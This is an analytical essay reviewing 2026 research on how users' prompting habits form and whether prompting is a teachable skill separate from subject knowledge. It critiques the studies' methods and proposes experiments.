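*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) traced how individual users' wording changed over time. The researchers used WildChat, a collection of a million ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, shared with consent by people using a chat page on Hugging Face. Removing users with three sessions or fewer left 139,535 sessions from 7,955 users. Most of the results concern 2,032 "core users", who had at least ten sessions and were active over at least 15 days.

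The logs identify users only by an anonymised internet address, so people sharing an office could be counted as one user. ChatGPT had already been public for months when collection began, so a person's first session in the logs may not have been their first with a chatbot.

Prompts differ mainly because tasks differ, so the researchers had to separate a prompt's wording from its task. An earlier project had divided each opening message into the request, supporting context such as a pasted article, any role for the model to play, and the "expression", which is the remaining wording. "Please summarise this article" and "Please write a song about my cat" have the same expression, "Please [request]", though the tasks are unrelated.

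Zhu and colleagues then used a language model to turn each expression into a list of numbers, so that expressions with similar meanings got similar lists. The distance between two lists measures how different the expressions are, and is 0 if they are identical. One user in the logs started with "Please, [request]", then tried "i need [request]", and by the fourth of seven sessions was typing only the request.

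### How soon habits settle

To count a user's ways of asking, Zhu and colleagues treated an expression as a new kind if its distance from all the user's earlier kinds was above a threshold. They counted kinds of request in the same way. For core users, these formulas fit the averages after i sessions almost perfectly:

**Kinds of request ≈ 0.645 · i + 0.898**

**Kinds of expression ≈ 1.004 · ln(i + 0.768) + 0.450**

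| Sessions so far | Kinds of request | Kinds of expression |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 7.3 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 13.8 | 3.5 |

Users kept bringing new tasks at a steady rate, but after about five sessions they had adopted most of the expressions they would use. Different thresholds gave the same pattern.

These counts alone don't prove that habits formed during use. Someone who arrived with three ways of asking and chose among them at random would also soon run out of new ones. The order of the sessions is better evidence, because expressions in neighbouring sessions became more alike as users gained experience, and this trend almost disappeared when the researchers shuffled each user's sessions. Shuffling keeps the same people in the comparison, so the trend can't come from repetitive users staying longer.

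Users didn't settle on the same habits. The average distance between different users' expressions stayed at about 0.156, compared with 0.08–0.11 between one user's neighbouring sessions. This suggests that either no style worked much better than the rest or users couldn't tell which one did.

People did adjust their wording for some kinds of task. It changed most when they wanted emotional support or company, and least when they wanted ideas or plans.

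### Early phrasings that come back

Zhu and colleagues also checked whether 13 common words and phrases in a user's first five sessions returned later. All 13 were between 5.7 and 49.4 times as frequent in the later sessions of users who had tried them early:

| Word or phrase | Later frequency, users who tried it early | Later frequency, other users | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 23% | 4.0% | 5.7 |
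| "please" | 29% | 2.5% | 11.5 |
| "can you" | 23% | 2.0% | 11.5 |
| "help" | 17% | 1.0% | 16.3 |
| "hi" | 21% | 0.42% | 49.4 |
| The letter "b", for comparison | 9.7% | 4.3% | 2.2 |

One explanation is that early attempts shape later ones. Another is that users differ from the start, so a polite person says "please" in the first week and continues to do so. Zhu and colleagues tried to separate these explanations with a statistical model that gives each user a baseline, and early use still multiplied the odds of later use by a factor of 13 to 242.

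But a personal baseline can't separate temperament from early habit, because both are fixed for each user. The logs look the same whether someone says "please" by temperament or tried it once by chance and kept doing it. The researchers say their data can't establish causes. Under either explanation, a person's first few prompts are a good guide to how they will write prompts months later.

Most of these phrases concern manner, which may be the least important part of a prompt. Meincke and colleagues found that politeness made almost no overall difference to GPT-4o. Supplying context still helps, but Zhu and colleagues left context out of their analysis because it varied too much. The users they studied could have become much better at choosing what to paste in while still writing "can you" above it.

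### The move to GPT-4

The chat page offered only GPT-3.5 at first and added GPT-4 about six months later. Zhu and colleagues found 246 users who had more than three sessions with each model. Near the end of their time with GPT-3.5, these users' expressions were nearly identical from one session to the next. Their first expressions with GPT-4 were mostly at a distance of 0.1–0.2 from those, about as much as a new user's first attempts differ from one another. These users seem to have started experimenting again when they tried the new model.

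The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that habits settle. The comparison measures how far the new expressions were from the old ones, so a user who changed once and then repeated the new wording would look much like someone who was experimenting. People also chose when to switch, and some may have switched because they had a new kind of task. A comparison with users who stayed on GPT-3.5 in the same months would have helped. Testing whether the new wording suited GPT-4 any better takes a controlled experiment, not just logs.

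### Why ordinary use may teach so little

Zhu and colleagues suggest that users stop experimenting because a chatbot nearly always gives them something usable. A vague prompt gets a fluent answer, not the error message a programmer sees after mistyping a command. If the answer is mediocre, users may conclude that the model can't do better. They never see what another prompt would have produced, so they have no reason to try one.

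Even a user who experiments will learn slowly, because answers vary from run to run. Suppose the usual prompt gets a good answer 60% of the time and an alternative gets one 70% of the time. Someone who tries each once will get two good answers or two bad ones 54% of the time, and learn nothing about which prompt is better. In the remaining cases, the worse prompt will give the better answer about 39% of the time.

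Polished output may make this problem worse. *The AI Fluency Index* (Anthropic, 2026) studied 9,830 conversations in which users exchanged several messages with Claude. When Claude produced something like a document or an app, users were 14.7 percentage points more likely to have stated their goal clearly, but 5.2 points less likely to notice missing context and 3.7 points less likely to check facts. They may have checked the output outside the conversation, for instance by running the code.

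In 85.7% of the conversations in the same report, users built on earlier replies to refine the work instead of accepting the first answer. The figure is high partly because Anthropic left out conversations without several exchanges. Zhu and colleagues analysed only opening messages, though, and someone with a fixed way of opening a conversation may still be good at correcting the replies.

Some users learn from the results of their prompts. For *Promptile*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine experienced ChatGPT users and collected 1,445 of their prompts. One user first asked for a narrative presentation that an unfamiliar audience could grasp quickly, then refined the request into "storytelling expression for academic settings" and used that phrase every time. Another said a prompt that performs badly isn't worth saving.

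People learn from this feedback only whether a prompt was good enough. The user with the storytelling phrase stopped looking once it worked, which is how Zhu and colleagues would expect a habit to form. Nine experienced users are too few to show what most people do.

The proposed cause remains untested. WildChat doesn't record whether users were satisfied, so researchers can't tell from its logs whether someone missed a better method or sensibly stopped looking for one. They could test the cause directly by occasionally showing some users the answer to an improved prompt beside the answer to their own, then checking whether those users changed how they asked.

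### Whether experienced users succeed more often

The March *Economic Index report* (Anthropic, 2026) measured whether conversations succeeded, which Zhu and colleagues could not do. It analysed a million conversations from one week in February and compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else. Claude judged whether each conversation had succeeded.

| Comparison | Advantage of longer-standing users |
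|---|---|
| All conversations | About 5 points |
| Within the same narrowly defined task | About 3 points |
| Same task, with model, type of use and country also held constant | About 4 points |

Comparing people on the same task matters because, as Anthropic had reported in January, Claude's success rate falls as tasks get longer. Longer-standing users' advantage shrank when Anthropic made this comparison, so on balance their tasks were probably ones that Claude handles well, even though the work needed more education.

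Anthropic calls the result consistent with learning by doing, but acknowledges that early adopters may differ from later ones and that it can't see people who signed up a year earlier and have since left. Departures alone could produce the whole gap. Suppose half of all new users succeed 70% of the time and the other half 60%, for an average of 65%. If everyone in the less successful half gives up within six months, the average rises 5 points to 70% without anyone learning anything.

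A smaller gap can appear if only some of the less successful users leave. If three-quarters of the less successful half leave and everyone else stays, the average rises by 3 points. The analysis counts conversations, so the long-standing group's average also rises if less successful users stay but come back less often, because they contribute fewer conversations to it.

Holding the task constant doesn't solve this problem, because the comparison is still between newcomers of all kinds and the people who chose to stay. Some evidence also suggests that those who stay tend to prompt differently from the start. Zhu and colleagues found that each increase of 0.01 in the average distance between a user's first four expressions was associated with about 5.6% more days of use. This could be because people with many different needs vary their wording more and have more occasions to return. Whatever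 the reason, long-standing users aren't a random sample of those who signed up.

Using Claude as the judge is another possible source of error. Its ratings rely only on the conversation, which doesn't show whether a plan worked or a report contained a mistake that the user missed. If experienced users describe their goals more clearly or confirm more often that they got what they wanted, Claude may rate their conversations higher for the same quality of work.

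Knowledge of the subject could also explain part of the gap. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. The rate of verified success was 15% in sessions where the user seemed to be a novice at the task, compared with 28–33% for users at intermediate level or above. If people who know their field are more likely to keep using Claude, long-time users will do better for a reason that has little to do with prompting.

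### How prompts changed between 2023 and 2025

In *How to Do Things with Prompts*, Šekrst and Karlić (2026) compared 1,000 English prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025, all from ChatGPT conversations that users had shared publicly. Language models labelled the prompts, and the researchers checked and corrected the labels.

The share of task prompts that named the action, as in "translate this to English", fell from 62.9% to 48.0%. More users wrote fragments such as "to English" or pasted text with no instruction. The share of requests with polite or social phrases fell from 16.2% to 10.9%.

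Some of the change comes from longer conversations, in which a message like "try again" relies on what came before. But the share of opening prompts that named the action also fell, from 67.6% of 296 prompts in 2023 to 55.4% of 251 in 2025. A drop of that size is unlikely to be due to chance.

Šekrst and Karlić think users have learned that the model can work out what they want. If so, leaving things out may be a sensible way to save typing. A user who pastes in an error message without a question will usually get an explanation of the error, and typing "explain this error" would add little. But the habit could also lead to worse replies if the model has to guess the purpose or the audience. The researchers didn't score the replies, so their data can't show which outcome is more common.

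These results may be compatible with the stable habits that Zhu and colleagues found, because new users can change the average even if no individual changes. Suppose people who were using ChatGPT in 2023 still name the action in 68% of their opening prompts in 2025, while newcomers do so in 51%. If newcomers write three-quarters of the 2025 prompts, the overall share falls to about 55%. Šekrst and Karlić acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of new users from changes in existing users' habits. Publicly shared conversations may also differ from private ones, and a small preliminary sample from an online community that discusses prompting showed the opposite trends.

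*Three Years with Classroom AI in Introductory Programming* (2026) compared students who took a programming course in 2023, 2024 and 2025. In 2023, 42.7% of their prompts asked the AI to write or complete code, and only 8.0% asked it to check code. By 2025, students were using it more for debugging. Each year had different students, so the change may reflect what they had learned elsewhere before the course.

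### Heavy users and the "capability overhang"

OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) tries to measure the overhang that Mollick also describes. It counts reasoning tokens, the text a model produces while thinking before it answers. In January 2026, among subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan, a user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median user. The difference per message was almost threefold, so part of the gap comes from heavy users sending more messages. Even among active users with business accounts, 14% had never used reasoning and 19% had never used data analysis.

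Someone who uses more reasoning isn't necessarily getting better results from the same task. In its June 2026 *Economic Index report*, Anthropic (2026) found that work conversations about building apps used more than three times as many tokens as the median work conversation, while a typical explanation used about a fifth as many as the median, a difference of more than fifteenfold. A subscriber who builds apps could easily use seven times as much reasoning as one who asks for explanations, even if both prompt equally well.

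In *How will OpenAI compete?* (2026), the technology analyst Benedict Evans writes that talk of a capability gap seems "a way to avoid saying that you don't have clear product-market fit", meaning a product that clearly meets a need. According to OpenAI, 80% of ChatGPT users sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or under three a day, and only 5% of users pay. Evans argues that people who can't think of a use for ChatGPT on an average day won't necessarily find one with a better model. They may not know what to type into an empty box, or a chatbot may be the wrong product for what they need.

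Evans's figures don't support his further claim that these users come only a couple of times a week at most. A person who sends 900 messages a year sends about 17 a week, which could easily be several conversations. His figures also cover all users, most of whom pay nothing, whereas OpenAI's sevenfold gap is among subscribers. But his main point holds, because we would expect low use both from people who don't know what the model can do and from people who have no need for it. OpenAI can't distinguish these groups with its measurements, and it has an obvious interest in the first explanation, which implies that people should use the model more.

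The gap in usage between companies has grown quickly. According to OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026), the heaviest-using tenth of its business customers produced 2.6 times as many output tokens per active user as typical customers in January and 8.3 times as many in June. By then, the coding agent Codex produced 64% of these customers' tokens. Agents write far more per request than chatbots do, so the gap may have widened largely because some firms adopted agents sooner than others.

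Neither OpenAI nor Evans measures the elicitation gap, the difference between what a model can do and what users get it to do. Heavy users may have found more tasks to delegate without learning to get better results on each one.

### What following the same people would add

At least two explanations could reconcile the findings on individual users. People may keep the same phrases for years while improving at things that Zhu and colleagues didn't measure, such as choosing tasks, supplying context and correcting drafts. People who have used Claude longer go back and forth with it more and hand over whole tasks less often, but The Decoder reports that in Claude Code, people give the model more freedom as they gain experience. Alternatively, hardly anyone may improve, and the successful users may just be the ones who stay. The studies cover different products, models and years, so each explanation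 could be true in some cases.

Records that follow the same people over time would help show whether users get better at prompting with experience. A company could compare each account's conversations in its first month with those in its seventh. It would have to account for improvements in the models, for instance by measuring how newcomers' success rates change over the same period. If an account's success rate rises from 62% to 70% while the rate for newcomers rises from 62% to 67%, about 3 points of the gain could be due to experience. But people who leave in the second month would still be missing from the later figures.

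A study outside the product could include people who had given up on it. Researchers would recruit new users and test all of them in their first week and again six months later, on the same version of the model. There would be two sets of tasks, and half the people would start on each, so that differences in difficulty wouldn't look like improvement. The graders wouldn't know which stage the work came from. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 65% to 69%, the researchers would need roughly 2,200 independent results at each stage, which is a lot for a laboratory experiment but very little for a company with millions of users.

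Anthropic plans to compare new and experienced users in its research on fluency. It has also let three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and METR, study its usage data in a pilot programme it hopes to expand. The groups worked with aggregate results to protect privacy. To study how users learn, Anthropic would have to link each person's conversations over time before combining them.

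## Whether prompting skill can be taught and how it differs from subject knowledge

Ordinary use may teach people little about prompting, so lessons might do better. But lessons can only help if prompting takes some skill beyond knowledge of the subject, and people who use these models every day disagree about whether it does.

### Four parts of the skill

Suppose a tenant in England has moved out of a flat, and the landlord is keeping £300 of the deposit because of a stain on the carpet. The tenant asks a chatbot:

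> Write an email to my landlord about my deposit.

The reply will probably be fluent and nearly useless, because the model has to guess what happened. A better request would be:

> Write an email asking my landlord for the £300 he has kept from my deposit for a carpet stain. I've attached the move-in and move-out inventories. Check whether the move-in inventory lists the stain, and quote the line if it does. I'd like to avoid a formal dispute, so keep it polite and under 200 words.

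The new version states the goal, getting £300 back without a dispute, and supplies the two inventories as context. Writing it also depends on knowing what the model can do. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a letter-writer might not realise that it can compare two documents, and someone who has never seen a model misreport a document might not ask for the exact line. The fourth part, judging the answer, comes afterwards, when the tenant looks up the quoted line in the inventory and checks that the email doesn't threaten to go to court.

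A housing adviser would also bring subject knowledge. English law requires landlords to register most deposits with a protection scheme, and a landlord who hasn't done so may owe the tenant a penalty. An adviser would ask about this at once, but no course on prompting would teach the tenant to. A good model's answer may include the point even if the tenant doesn't ask about it, in which case the adviser's knowledge adds less.

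*Getting good at AI takes time and practice* (Goedecke, 2026) gives examples of these parts from software engineering. Newcomers ask an AI agent to "solve my issue" without saying what the issue is, while skilled users say what they want and why. Goedecke struggled to connect GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, to some outside tools before he realised he could ask Copilot to do it. Reviewing AI-written code also takes different habits, because the code rarely contains the off-by-one errors that people make but often guards against problems that don't matter.

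### Learning by trial and error

*Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues, 2023), an early study of beginners, followed ten people with no expertise in AI as they tried to improve a chatbot built on GPT-3. They tinkered instead of testing systematically, and they generalised too much from single successes and failures. They also expected the model to take instructions the way a person would. That expectation may do less harm now that models follow instructions far better, but one good answer is still weak evidence that a prompt works.

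People can learn quickly when they get clear feedback. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2025) analyses an experiment from December 2023 in which 1,893 people tried to reproduce a target picture with an image generator. Each participant had at least ten attempts, could see the target throughout, and could earn a bonus for a close match. The researchers randomly assigned participants to OpenAI's DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 silently rewrote every prompt.

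People using DALL-E 3 without rewriting got closer to the target. They also wrote prompts that were 24% longer, with more description. To separate the effect of the better model from the effect of the changed prompts, Jahani and colleagues ran each group's prompts on both models. The table shows the change in a computed similarity score, relative to DALL-E 2 with the prompts people wrote for it:

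| Prompts written by users of | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 0 | +0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 | +0.0020 (could be chance) | +0.0164 |

Running the old prompts on the new model produced about half of the total gain. The other half came from people changing how they prompted, and those changes improved the old model's results little or not at all. The total gain was small, at 0.19 standard deviations, and the estimate of the prompting effect is imprecise (p = 0.024), so prompting's true share could be well above or below half.

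GPT-4's rewriting removed 58% of the gain. It often added irrelevant details or slightly changed the user's meaning. GPT-4 received only the prompt, without access to the target picture.

Jahani and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether these findings apply to text. The journal version of *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* distinguishes tasks with a clear target, such as writing code to solve a specific problem, from open-ended creative ones. Copying a picture has a clear target, so the result seems more likely to apply to programming than to writing a poem. But people who ask for text can seldom compare the answer they got with an ideal one, so they have less to learn from. Shortening prompts may also be more useful than lengthening them, since Anthropic and OpenAI now recommend shorter prompts for their newest models.

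The finding about rewriting probably carries over in one respect, since a program that rewrites the tenant's first request can improve its style but can't add the £300 or the inventories. The automatic prompt search by Agrawal and colleagues improved text prompts, but it could learn from scores and feedback. Its prompts also worked fairly well across text models, which suggests that adapting to each model matters less than it did in the experiment with pictures. Researchers could check this by repeating that experiment with two chat models and tasks that a program can score.

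### Prompt Coach

In *Prompt Coach*, Mehra, Singi and colleagues (2026) tested a tutor for programmers that runs inside their code editor. It scores a prompt from 0 to 100 on eight qualities, such as clarity, constraints and error handling, and asks about the weak ones. For example, if a prompt leaves out error handling, the tutor might ask what the program should do when the input list is empty.

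Fifteen professional developers at the consulting firm Accenture each wrote prompts for three programming tasks, spent 60 minutes with the tutor, and then wrote prompts for three new tasks without it. Their average score rose from 63.04 to 71.69, and 13 of the 15 improved. Scores for constraints and error handling rose by about 16 points each, while the clarity score, already the highest, stayed the same.

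OpenAI's GPT-4.1 powered the tutor, graded the developers' prompts before and after the tutoring, and was the model the prompts were written for. It graded them on the same eight qualities the tutor had taught, so a developer who learned to add a sentence about errors and another about constraints would get a higher score whether or not the program improved. Longer instructions don't always help, as Anthropic's cut to Claude Code's system prompt showed. Mehra and colleagues never scored the code that the prompts produced, although their tasks came from APPS, a benchmark that normally runs programs against tests. The study also had no comparison group, so some of the rise in scores could come from practice or from easier tasks in the second round.

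Mehra and colleagues infer that prompting is a distinct skill because the developers' years of experience correlated only weakly (0.11) with their starting scores. With 15 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.43 to 0.59, so the true correlation could be fairly strong. Years of experience are also a rough measure of programming knowledge, and the prompt scores have the weaknesses already described.

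### Trials that scored the finished work

Tran, Marwan and Price (2026), in *Teaching Prompt-Based Programming with LLMs*, scored the programs produced from students' prompts instead of the prompts themselves. They randomly assigned sessions of first-year engineering students to a 45-minute lesson on either prompting or reading code. Before and after the lesson, the students did eight problems in which they saw examples of inputs and outputs, worked out the rule and asked a model to write a program that followed it. Each program's score depended on how many tests it passed.

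The prompting lesson taught students to specify the input, the output and the steps between them, to give an example, and to think about unusual cases such as an empty list. Among the 55 students in the analysis, scores rose by 10.8 percentage points after this lesson and 1.1 points after the other lesson. The estimated advantage is encouraging but uncertain, at 0.76 of a problem out of eight (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 1.53, p = 0.056). If the estimate is right, a trial would need about 120 students to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Much larger trials are practical, since *Transforming GenAI Policy to Prompting Instruction* (2026) describes one with 979 students in an introductory computer science course.

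Even a clear result would have been partly ambiguous, because only the prompting group practised this type of problem during the lesson. One of the researchers had designed the lesson and taught both groups.

The students' confidence in their prompting rose by 35.4 points out of 100 after the prompting lesson, but it also rose by 21.9 points after the lesson on reading code, which had barely changed their scores. That second rise is a good reason to discount opinions such as those of the 15 developers who used Prompt Coach, all of whom agreed that it had improved their prompt-writing.

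*Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap. The researchers work for Microsoft, which makes the assistant the employees used. Half the employees learned to treat the assistant as a "thought partner", giving it context and refining its answers over several turns. The other half got standard training in its features. Each person then wrote a response to three concerns about the company's use of AI, and GPT-4o mini graded it out of 20.

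In the comparison the researchers had planned, the average score was 18.1 after the thought-partner training and 17.3 after the standard training, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.223). But 68% of all the documents had received full marks, leaving little room for improvement, so the researchers also compared the share of perfect scores, which was 77.0% after the thought-partner training and 61.8% after the standard training (p = 0.022).

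That difference disappears when the people who submitted nothing are counted. Only 87 of the 194 people in the thought-partner group handed in a document, compared with 123 of 194 in the standard group. Of everyone assigned to each group, 35% produced a perfect document after the thought-partner training and 39% after the standard training. The missing documents may have had little to do with the training, because the thought-partner group worked in the afternoon and had just done a frustrating exercise. Pairs had to hold a video call and have the assistant draft a plan from the transcript, and many couldn't connect. The experiment therefore provides little evidence either way about thought-partner training.

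### Terence Tao's conversation with ChatGPT

In July 2026, AI found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, the old conjecture that if a polynomial map's Jacobian determinant is a non-zero constant, another polynomial map can undo it. *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) covered the reaction. The mathematician Terence Tao discussed the counterexample with ChatGPT and published the conversation.

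In *LLMs reward expertise*, Goedecke (2026) uses this conversation to argue that subject knowledge is the most important prompting skill. He notes that Tao's messages are short and respond to the gist of an answer instead of going through it point by point. When something looks wrong, Tao doesn't contradict the model directly but says, for instance, "this looks more complex than I was hoping for". Tao also makes several of the leaps in reasoning himself and almost never follows the model's advice about what to do next. The model's answers are much more concise than those Goedecke gets when he asks about mathematics, and he attributes the difference to Tao's evident expertise.

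Anyone can copy Tao's short messages, but Goedecke says he couldn't have got as far as Tao even with unlimited tokens, because he wouldn't have known which idea in a long answer mattered or which part looked odd. Similarly, in his own work, knowing a codebase lets him ask, "but don't we already do X?"

The example is persuasive about mathematical research, where a person has to understand the model's answers to steer it. It is weaker evidence about how much prompting skill matters, because Tao is also an experienced user of AI. It would be fairer to compare him with an equally good mathematician who had hardly used a chatbot. It is also hard to tell how much of the solution was already in the model. Goedecke writes that the information is there and that it takes a very smart person to pull it out, but some of Tao's suggestions must have supplied part of the solution, as a textbook chapter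 in a prompt would.

### The view that there is no separate skill

Some people go further than Goedecke and deny that prompting takes any skill. He reports two of their arguments. One is that everybody talks to the same models, so a practised user gets the same results as a beginner. The other is that the tricks people learn stop working when the next model comes out, so they may as well tell the model what they want. A more careful sceptic would accept that results differ but say the differences come from subject knowledge and clear writing, which people needed long before chatbots.

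Goedecke rejects both arguments, arguing that supplying context and recognising a model's typical mistakes take practice. This doesn't quite answer the careful version, since a good manager also explains a task's purpose and learns an employee's weaknesses. David Holtz, who worked on the experiment with image generators, told Columbia Business School that prompting is more like managing people than writing software. Prompting skill could therefore be distinct from subject knowledge without being new or specific to AI.

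*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) provides better evidence that ability with AI is partly separate from subject knowledge. In the data it analyses, 667 people answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first working alone and then with either GPT-4o or a small Llama model. Riedl and Weidmann used a statistical model to estimate each person's ability alone and with AI, adjusting for question difficulty.

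People's ability to answer questions alone only partly predicted their ability with AI. The estimated correlation was 0.34, or 0.64 among people who had answered six questions alone instead of three, whereas it would be almost perfect if doing well with AI depended only on knowing the subject. The higher figure is probably closer to the truth, because six questions measure a person's ability better. Even at 0.64, solo ability accounts for only about 41% of the variation in ability with AI. Solo ability still helped people working with AI, but a given advantage in it was worth a little under half as much as when they worked alone.

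The remaining variation may come from prompting, but people also differ in effort and in how readily they accept a wrong answer. Riedl and Weidmann used language models to rate how far each user's messages took account of what the AI knew and could do. Users with higher ratings got better replies from the AI, but users who did better alone did not. The researchers acknowledge, however, that a clear, complete prompt may earn a high rating even if its writer never thought about what the AI knew. Most participants could also at least understand the study's questions, whereas most would not understand Tao's.

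*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 179 students spent three days teaching themselves how language models work, some with ChatGPT and some with other resources. The students with ChatGPT averaged 56% on the final exam, compared with 48% for the rest. Skill at using AI predicted who gained more from ChatGPT, while grades and prior knowledge did not. Novices gained more than advanced students only if they had that skill.

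The weak point is the measure of skill, which Anand and Idan list in one place among the students' self-assessments and elsewhere say they inferred from behaviour. Students who are good with chatbots may also find it easier to learn about them. And the exam measured what students had learned, not the quality of work they could produce with AI. *Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?* (2026) illustrates the difference. Among groups of programming students who prompted in different ways, including one that wrote high-quality prompts for debugging, only those who wrote high-quality prompts aimed at understanding learned significantly more than average (p = 0.044).

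One of Anand and Idan's results favours Goedecke's view. Novices with ChatGPT who were also given a list of topics to study, in order, averaged 45%, compared with 38% for novices with ChatGPT but no list. Those with the least skill at using AI seemed to benefit most. Both results fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. An extra hour of study a day made no difference. If the list did help, part of what looked like poor prompting was not knowing which topics to ask about.

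The lesson that Tran and colleagues tested also mixes prompting skill with subject knowledge. Thinking of the empty list is good prompting, but programmers learned to do it long before language models existed. In the same trial, students solved about 0.56 more problems for each additional standard deviation of programming experience.

### Crossing subject knowledge with training

An experiment could separate the two by varying both. Researchers could recruit housing advisers and nurses and have everyone use the same model on tasks from both fields, so that each person is an expert on half the tasks and a novice on the rest. Half of each profession, chosen at random, would take a prompting course first, and the others would take an equally long course on something else. Graders would score the finished work without knowing who had produced it. These invented scores show four patterns the results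 might follow:

| What matters | Novice, untrained | Novice, trained | Expert, untrained | Expert, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only subject knowledge | 50% | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| Only prompting skill | 50% | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| Both, independently | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Training helps only people who know the subject | 50% | 50% | 70% | 80% |

If the course had no effect, it might have been a bad course, so the researchers should also test everyone without AI. If the same people do unusually well with AI in both fields, compared with what they can do alone, they have some separate ability even if the course failed to teach it.

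The experts could write a page of relevant facts for another group of novices. If these novices then did as well as the experts, the experts' advantage would come from information that anyone can paste into a prompt. If they still did worse, it would come from judging answers and choosing the next question, which is what Goedecke thinks Tao does.

The experiment would have to be large, because finding out whether training helps experts ten points more than novices takes about four times as many results as detecting an overall ten-point benefit from training.

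### How long a learned technique lasts

Tran et al., Mehra et al. and Farach et al. all tested people on the day of their training, with the same model they had trained on, so the results can't show how much people remember months later or whether what they learned still works on a new model.

Some parts of the skill will probably become obsolete sooner than others. Fixed phrases go first, and Goedecke counts "think step by step" among the tricks that current models no longer need. Advice about a particular model's behavior can become harmful, as the reversals in Anthropic's guides show. Stating the goal and supplying context should stay useful much longer, since even a much better model would still need the tenant's inventories.

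Goedecke argues that a sense of what models can do also lasts surprisingly well, because new models mostly improve at what the old ones already did well. But there are large exceptions. For example, someone who learned from GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 not to give models puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-3 would have been wrong by November, when GPT-6.2 Astra came out.

Old techniques can also keep working on a new model while falling short of what it allows. Prompts written for DALL-E 2 gave better pictures on DALL-E 3, so the people who wrote them would have had no obvious reason to change them, but people who had practised on DALL-E 3 did better still. Jahani and colleagues warn that adapting too closely to one model may make it harder to adjust to the next. A course might therefore have more lasting benefits if it taught people to retry a few old failures and compare a few prompts whenever the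 model changes. Testing this would require a trial that follows students through at least one change of model.
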